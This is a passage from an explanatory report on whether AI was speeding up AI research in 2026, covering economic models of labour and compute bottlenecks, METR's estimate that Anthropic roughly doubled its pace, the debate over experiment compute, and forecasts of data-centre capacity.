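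Both later co-wrote a broader paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls these findings "inconclusive". It suggests that a company could settle the question by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

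### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Without good data from AI companies, modellers have borrowed elasticities from other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would severely limit how fast AI research could go. Tom Davidson argues against this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration that sustains itself through better algorithms, without new hardware.

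Davidson works out what such elasticities would mean if labour and compute had equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.5, algorithmic progress could never exceed twice its present speed, no matter how many AI researchers a company had or how brilliant they were. At 0.7 the ceiling is about 6x, and at 0.83 it is 32x. He finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x doubtful, so he thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

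He also doubts that the borrowed figures apply. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that making everyone at a company as good as its best researcher would speed up progress sixfold. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms take time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and AI researchers might do so in weeks.

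These are good reasons to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but they don't show what the right figure is. That depends on what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

**Smaller experiments.** If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. The usual reply is that some findings appear only at full scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods work on large models but not on small ones. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

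The same article describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with $3 \times 10^{16}$. Someone who had tested only the smaller size would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at the larger one. But both runs were tiny by modern standards, and comparing them was enough to show that the advantage grew with scale. Researchers can sometimes spot a trend like this with little compute and extrapolate.

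It is unclear how far results from small experiments extrapolate. Extending the same trend to $10^{23}$ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000x, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, researchers who rely on small experiments will miss many of the most valuable ideas, or at least be unsure which ones to trust.

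**Better experiments.** AI researchers could also propose better ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. The need for full-scale tests is a weaker objection here, because a company that wastes fewer large runs learns more from the ones it can run. But if half of a company's experiment compute goes to tests that a perfect researcher would skip, even perfect judgement would only double the number of useful tests.

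Davidson's most important point is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips.

The objection is that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and better algorithms don't let a company run more of these because the largest models use those algorithms too. Davidson replies that the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

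This is a strong argument against treating research labour and compute as strict complements, but Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt the historical evidence behind it. In the Gundlach experiments, most of the gain between the LSTM and the modern Transformer came from two changes whose benefits grew with training compute. Companies could have kept measuring fast algorithmic progress mainly because they kept building larger models, even if they were finding few new ideas. If so, the record suggests that algorithmic progress would slow if training runs stopped growing, and it doesn't show that researchers can do without large experiments.

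AI researchers may depend less on scale if they can keep producing better data and training exercises. The article attributes much of recent algorithmic progress to data, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. However, nobody has established whether gains from data also grow with scale.

Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, once AI automates AI research, effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. The Epoch AI article predicts strong compute bottlenecks but still puts the chance of such a jump at about 15%. The speed-ups at issue for 2027 and 2028 are far smaller, and they require much less of Davidson's argument to be right.

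### Ideas get harder to find

The formulas above give the speed of progress at one moment, but the same effort produces less as researchers use up the easier ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI companies have already made and cannot repeat. They removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

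The standard equation for this is

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $\dot{A}$ is how much it improves per unit of time. $R$ is research effort, the combined contribution of labour and experiment compute, and $\delta$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their effort less than doubles progress. The larger $\beta$ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

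With returns of 1, research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling every year. Suppose a company is doing this, with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, when AI suddenly multiplies its labour by ten. Under Greenblatt's formula, research effort jumps 3.5x. If it then goes on tripling each year as before, efficiency rises 8x in the first year instead of 3x, but only about 3.6x in the second. The company stays well ahead of where it would have been, but its pace is almost back to normal. The pace would stay higher only if research effort kept growing faster than before.

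Better algorithms may also provide more AI labour, for example by letting a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If labour were the only input, progress would then accelerate without outside help as long as the returns to research were above 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. His own estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham and colleagues get 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year.

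Fixed experiment compute makes the test harder to pass. In the Cobb-Douglas case, only the labour part of research effort grows, so the returns must be multiplied by the labour exponent. With an exponent of one third, Ho and Whitfill find that all their estimates drop below 1. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 1.04, and the other central estimates all fall below 0.7. But if Davidson is right that better algorithms increase the number of useful experiments as well as the effective amount of labour, most of this reduction disappears.

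Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out experiment compute. Even without that bottleneck, progress became self-sustaining in only 49% of his simulations, and adding it could only lower that share. The largest source of uncertainty, at 45% of the total, was how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If returns are below 1, progress could still speed up in 2027 or 2028, but the faster pace would fade unless compute or the research workforce kept growing quickly.

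### Dividing the work among many researchers

In the equation above, each extra researcher adds less than the last, but there is no limit to what they can achieve together, so a large enough team could make a decade of progress in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

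Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a project can absorb at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is software that lets many AI agents work as a team. When research effort grows faster than these tools improve, the tools become the bottleneck.

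Two things limit how much extra chips and researchers can speed up AI research. First, some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a team run more experiments at once but don't make any single one much shorter. If a test takes six weeks and the next test depends on its result, a team can complete only about eight rounds in a year. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next, which gets harder as teams grow.

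AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many of them can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

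Progress after that jump depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research effort, the standard result holds. If it lags somewhat behind, an intelligence explosion can still happen, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured this. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

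The limit already affects how to read figures on AI labour. By August 2026, for example, interactive agents had increased total working hours at Anthropic sevenfold. Putting 7x into Greenblatt's formula gives algorithmic progress about 2.9 times as fast, but his $L$ stands for everyone working faster, not for more workers. If the agents' hours were worth only as much as those of the AI Futures Project's parallel coders, the sevenfold increase would raise research effort by only about 1.3x.

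## How fast AI was improving in 2026, and why

The most detailed measurement of the pace of progress in 2026 is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said that a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that most, but not all, of the team shared this view.

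### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on each stage of training, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

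The date each model became available to most Anthropic employees was useful data. METR can use it to put a model on the graph even if the public never gets access. The date also shows when the model could start helping to build the next one.

Much of this evidence is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

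The credibility of that judgement depends partly on METR's independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz points out, however, that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming what it already believed.

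Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### The evidence from benchmarks

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

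That interval understates the uncertainty. It accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, and it assumes a particular distribution of question difficulty. Suppose a new model raises the score on a benchmark from 90% to 95%. It has improved a little if the questions it newly solves are only slightly harder than the ones older models could solve, and a lot if they are much harder. The score is the same in both cases, so the estimated improvement depends on the assumption about difficulty. This matters most for recent models, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

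METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well. The AECI alone is therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons across developers misleading. If the second explanation is right, the 1.9x figure is more credible.

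Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up also depend on when the faster trend is assumed to start. After announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.86x in its models' progress if the faster trend started with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 4.28x if it started with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The second estimate is higher because the new trend covers only two months and ends with an unusually strong model.

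The unreleased models continue the steeper line after Mythos, which weakens the argument that Mythos was a one-off jump and the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could make that argument. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9x.

But the internal models don't remove doubts about the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration. METR lists this as one reason the true figure could be lower.

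### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

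Whether the figure is just below or just above two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches a threshold when it observes or expects two things:

- Its capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

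METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models Anthropic had by July 15 had plausibly crossed this early-warning threshold, though METR agreed the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, also thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

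Anthropic and METR both put the pace near two, though neither could rule out a substantially different figure. The cause of the acceleration is harder to determine.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI would have raised it from 1x to about 1.8x, and other factors would account for the rest. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

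*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Training compute kept growing, but it would have had to grow faster than before to cause the change of pace. The extra progress must then have come mostly from better methods, better data or other improvements in how Anthropic uses its training compute.

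The interviews suggest that AI could have helped by making ideas quicker to implement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main cause only later.

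These factors are hard to separate. If a company hires more researchers and gives all of them better AI tools, each new researcher adds more than before and each tool has more users. METR saw internal measurements that could have helped separate the effects, but outsiders can't judge how well. The 80% is best read as the opinion of well-informed people rather than a calculation that others can repeat.

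METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute, and no other obvious obstacle to further acceleration, over the next twelve months. But the analysis behind this is redacted.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra estimates how much in three steps.

She starts from her estimate that algorithmic efficiency has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. The lower figure applies if efficiency supplied two thirds of past progress, and the higher one if it supplied half. She then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration and the overall pace may have less than doubled.

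Next she works out how much extra labour this takes. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5 in the Cobb-Douglas formula, and that experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which is 4x to 9x. The answer is sensitive to the exponent:

| Labour exponent | Labour needed for 2x algorithmic progress | For 2.5x | For 3x |
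|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.33 (Ho and Whitfill) | 8.2x | 16x | 28x |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic had been using up the easy improvements at the faster pace for several months, so she raises her estimate to about 10x. She calls this very uncertain.

The 10x refers to serial labour acceleration, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

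She finds support in informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and people have misjudged their own speed before.

The adjustment for harder ideas could easily be larger than Cotra's. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, that it has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months, and that the returns to research are 1, meaning that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the same pace. Research effort would then have to be about 5.7 times what it would otherwise have been. With an exponent of 0.5 and no extra experiment compute, that would require about 32 times the labour. With returns of 1.89, the highest of the central estimates in the previous section, it would require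 about 15 times the labour. If algorithmic progress has only doubled in speed, the same calculation gives 7 to 12 times, which is closer to Cotra's figure.

An uplift of 32x at Anthropic is hard to believe because people still take part in all of the research. Thomas Kwa estimated an uplift of only about 2.5x from the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers write, although that was for spring 2026 and the models have improved since. In the same July note for METR (2026), Kwa guessed that AI would double the overall output of research and development at a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. Greenblatt's formula gives the same uplift for doubling algorithmic progress alone. Cotra's figure is higher partly because she counts the contribution of training compute, which AI hasn't sped up.

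Either AI has made Anthropic's researchers far more productive than other evidence suggests, or something other than labour has changed. Experiment compute is the obvious candidate, because Cotra's calculation assumes it kept growing at its old rate.

### More experiment compute as part of the explanation

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that this assumption is probably wrong, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute.

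His argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, algorithmic progress becomes about 1.66 times as fast. Each chip used for experiments also becomes about 1.66 times as valuable to the company, because researchers have more ideas waiting to be tested. If the price of compute hasn't changed, the company should keep adding chips until an extra one is worth no more than it was before. In this formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so the company stops when experiment compute has also grown 2.5x. Algorithmic progress is then 2.5 times as fast.

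Labour, meaning AI's direct effect on researchers, contributed a factor of $2.5^{0.55}$ to that increase, and the extra compute contributed a factor of $2.5^{0.45}$. Their shares on a logarithmic scale are therefore 55% and 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, gives the result as 44% for AI, 36% for experiment compute and 20% unexplained.

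This would also shrink the uplift that Cotra inferred. If experiment compute grows in step with labour, making algorithmic progress 2x to 3x as fast takes only 2x to 3x the labour at the start, rather than 4x to 9x. Kwa's estimate of 2.5x falls within the 2x to 3x range.

The weak point is Tadepalli's assumption that the marginal cost of compute is constant, so the company can always get another chip for what the last one cost. He concedes that this is probably false. A company short of chips has to buy more in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers, and each chip it diverts does more harm than the last. If the marginal cost rises, the company adds less experiment compute, and AI's direct effect on researchers gets more of the credit.

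How much more follows from the same formula. If the marginal cost is proportional to $E^{\eta}$, where $E$ is experiment compute and $\eta$ (eta) measures how steeply the cost rises, AI's share of the joint credit is

$$\frac{0.55 + \eta}{1 + \eta}$$

The table shows what this means for a company whose researchers become four times as productive. The last column applies each share to METR's 80%, as Tadepalli does.

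| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of experiment compute | Growth in experiment compute | AI's share of joint credit | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5x | 2.0x | 72% | 57% |
| 2x | 1.6x | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5x | 1.5x | 81% | 64% |
| 4x | 1.3x | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli points out that AI's share of the joint credit reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5x with every doubling, which would be very steep. But his headline claim, that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, fails in this formula once the marginal cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling. That claim therefore depends on the price of compute being almost flat, whereas the claim that experiment compute contributed substantially holds even if the price rises much more steeply.

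Two other changes to the model would give compute more of the credit. If labour and compute are complements, the company has more reason to pay for scarce chips, and Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the joint credit then stays below 75% even if the marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. If the exponents reflect what companies spend, labour's exponent should be lower than 0.55, because companies spend more on research compute than on research staff. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 0.33, AI would get credit for about 26% of the whole acceleration at a constant price.

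Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute into experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the joint credit if, after a full year, the company had made less than a third of the ideal shift. He finds this implausible because he expects AI companies to reconsider every month how they allocate compute. Lack of money was probably not the obstacle either. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three to four times at OpenAI.

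METR's interviews fit the idea that compute had become more valuable. One researcher said staff were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code. Another described people trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. This takes more compute than testing one carefully chosen idea.

Still, Tadepalli infers the growth of experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, not from a measurement. Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute by disclosing how much compute it used for experiments before and after October 2025.

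Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as caused by AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra experiment compute, because that compute was worth buying only once AI had made researchers faster. Without AI, Anthropic would have lost both the faster researchers and the gains from the extra compute. If METR counted this way, its 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right.

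But the two figures have different implications if a company can't get more chips for experiments. The pace could stay high if AI's effect on researchers is enough by itself, but the shortage would weaken the effect if much of it came through extra compute. Tadepalli accepts METR's statement that experiment compute won't be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but thinks it is true because Anthropic can keep adding experiment compute. On that reading, the statement doesn't mean that the company could do without the additions.

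### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Not every leading company reported that AI tools were speeding up its research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

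Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to more compute and organisational investment. The difficulty, as in the argument over Anthropic, is that a company may invest more compute in research because AI has made its researchers more productive.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, later gave AI more credit. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

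The two statements can both be true. Ideas get harder to find, so Google DeepMind would have needed more research effort just to keep its old pace, and AI could have supplied much of it. In that case, AI would have contributed a lot to its models, and progress would have slowed without it, but the capability index would still have followed a straight line. The effect may also have grown between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing faster releases rather than faster growth in capability. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but this one is a reason not to assume that the October finding will still hold.

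### Public models in November

METR's November 20 update covers public models from several companies. Kinniment and colleagues conclude in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly", which describes the pace but not whether it has changed. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. The old version of METR's graph showed time horizons doubling about every four months, so even an unchanged trend would mean eightfold growth in a year.

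The update also shows that progress was weakest on tasks that require judgement, where models still did worse than on coding. They failed to design useful evaluations for METR and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is likely because AI companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The method works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because success may take months to show or have no clear definition. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he wasn't surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks and that much more work was needed on tests of this kind.

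METR's figure of 2x for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, so it may be a poor guide to these weaker skills. If judgement is what limits AI's contribution to research, that contribution will grow more slowly than fast progress on benchmarks suggests.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different models. The best evidence that Anthropic's faster trend continued after Mythos comes from its unreleased models, which outsiders can't include in comparisons of public models. A speed-up inside a company shows up in public data only when the company releases its next model, and the delay can grow if it keeps its best models for internal use.

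Anthropic and Google DeepMind also measure progress on their own separate indexes, and METR's other measure is the length of tasks models can complete. A company can choose benchmarks that leave its models more room to improve, and its index will rise faster if it trains heavily on similar skills. Even from a single set of scores, METR's estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the assumptions. The same underlying change may therefore appear as a 1.4x acceleration on one index and none on another.

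The choice of baseline could also explain part of Anthropic's measured acceleration, because METR compared the company's recent progress with a period that included a slow stretch. Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry sped up by about 90% in April 2024. A company that gained most of that speedup early would have a faster baseline and so would show less acceleration afterwards.

The companies may also actually have progressed at different speeds. Anthropic could have better coding agents for research, or have reorganised its work around them sooner. If so, Google DeepMind's index should rise faster as its own agents improve. If Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from hiring, a slow baseline or a one-time increase in experiment compute, its index should slow towards its old rate even as its models keep getting better at research.

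## Data-centre capacity coming online in 2027 and 2028

AI companies can add experiment compute only if they have data centres to house the chips. The industry measures data centres by their electrical power capacity, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That ranking uses IT power, the power needed by the computing hardware. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere, so two correct figures for the same building can differ by up to 40%.

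Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their maximum capacity on average. The amount of compute per gigawatt also varies between sites. In late November 2026, the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.25 GW of IT power and the computing power of 1.48 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, had 1.04 GW of IT power and the equivalent of 0.82 million H100s.

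### From announcement to working servers

Announcing a data centre commits a developer to very little. To proceed, the project needs land, permits and a source of power. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, consider a project past the riskiest phase once it has at least two of these, and preferably all three. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. During construction, builders put up the shell, fit the electrical and cooling equipment, connect the power and install the servers. A tenant may sign a lease before or during this work.

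A data centre takes between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch AI data reported in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). It can take more than four years counting from the purchase of the land. Epoch AI typically assumes that a building with a finished roof needs about 150 more days of work.

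A site in New Jersey shows how the last stages of construction can run late. In March 2025 its developer promised the cloud company Nebius 25 megawatts (MW) by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and fitting the mechanical and electrical systems took far longer. The site had about 25 MW in mid-December, and SemiAnalysis thinks it reached 50 MW in January or February 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call this pace very fast by industry standards.

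### Why the counts disagree

The largest capacity figures include projects at the earliest stages of development. By April 2026, developers had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 GW of large new loads, mostly data centres, in a state whose demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis classes 311 GW of data-centre demand there as phantom. Developers often make speculative requests, and the International Energy Agency warns against treating connection requests as a forecast. It expects only "a limited and uncertain share" of such projects to go ahead (IEA 2026).

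Planned capacity can easily be mistaken for capacity under construction. *A bend in the trajectory* (Munis, 2026) reported that US developers added "only" 25 GW in the last quarter of 2025. This must refer to planned projects, because another count puts the capacity added by large data centres worldwide in all of 2025 at a fraction of that.

The most widely quoted warning about delays comes from Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks energy projects. It counted 777 large data centres announced since 2024, with 190 GW of planned capacity, including at least 16 GW due to open in 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late. This is lower than the share with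 no signs of construction, which was up to nearly 70%, so the company seems to have allowed for some building work it hadn't recorded.

Bloomberg applied the same research to the United States, and other outlets turned it into the claim that half of the country's new data centres faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that two companies alone had more capacity under construction in the US than the 5 GW Sightline Climate listed for the whole country, and that most of the "delayed" projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Forecasts of electricity demand also suggest that the 5 GW figure is too low. S&P Global (2026) expected data-centre demand in 2026 to rise by 28% in Virginia and 36% in Texas, a combined increase of about 7 GW. Some of that growth, however, comes from companies filling buildings they had already finished.

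In July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that a firm called Currence expected 30% to 50% of 2026 capacity to be late. Currence's figures for sites, planned capacity and construction match Sightline Climate's from February. The July report is therefore probably not a new count, and it provides little evidence of how construction went in the first half of the year.

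| What the figure counts | Place and date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to connect large loads | Texas, April 2026 | over 410 GW |
| Large sites announced since 2024 (Sightline Climate) | World, early 2026 | 190 GW |
| Capacity under construction (SemiAnalysis) | World, October 2026 | 60 GW |
| Facility power at 99 AI sites (Epoch AI) | World, November 2026 | 20.4 GW |
| Capacity due to open in 2026 (Sightline Climate) | World, early 2026 | at least 16 GW |
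| The part of that 16 GW already under construction | World, early 2026 | about 5 GW |

### What builders delivered in 2025 and 2026

Of the 110 projects due to open in 2025, 26% were late, and developers quietly moved the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Developers would have had to build nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025 to deliver the 16 GW they had planned, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026).

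Epoch AI's satellite data allows a partial check on 2026. In June, Epoch AI published expected dates for the next stages of many large AI sites. For the five largest sites, the table compares those expectations with Epoch AI's late-November estimates, in H100 equivalents.

| Site | Expected in June | Estimate in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1.1 million by 1 July | 1.48 million |
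| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 0.82 million by 21 June | 0.82 million |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1.0 million by 1 October | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 0.74 million by 14 June | 0.77 million |

Four of the five projects had reached the expected level by late November, though some may have got there late. Only Meta's was clearly behind. These projects are among the best funded in the world, so smaller developers have probably done worse. Final completion dates also slip, even at strong companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave September 2027 as the date by which Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully operational, but by November 2026 Epoch AI had moved its estimate to the second quarter of 2028.

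Total AI capacity has grown quickly despite the delays. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that, based on satellite tracking, the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicted that US AI data centres would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The 99 sites Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, most of them in the US, already had 20.4 GW.

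### Forecasts for 2027

In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, predicted that the world would add 50 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027. SemiAnalysis had earlier forecast 43 GW. Their main evidence is what companies have already started or signed:

- About 60 GW was under construction worldwide.
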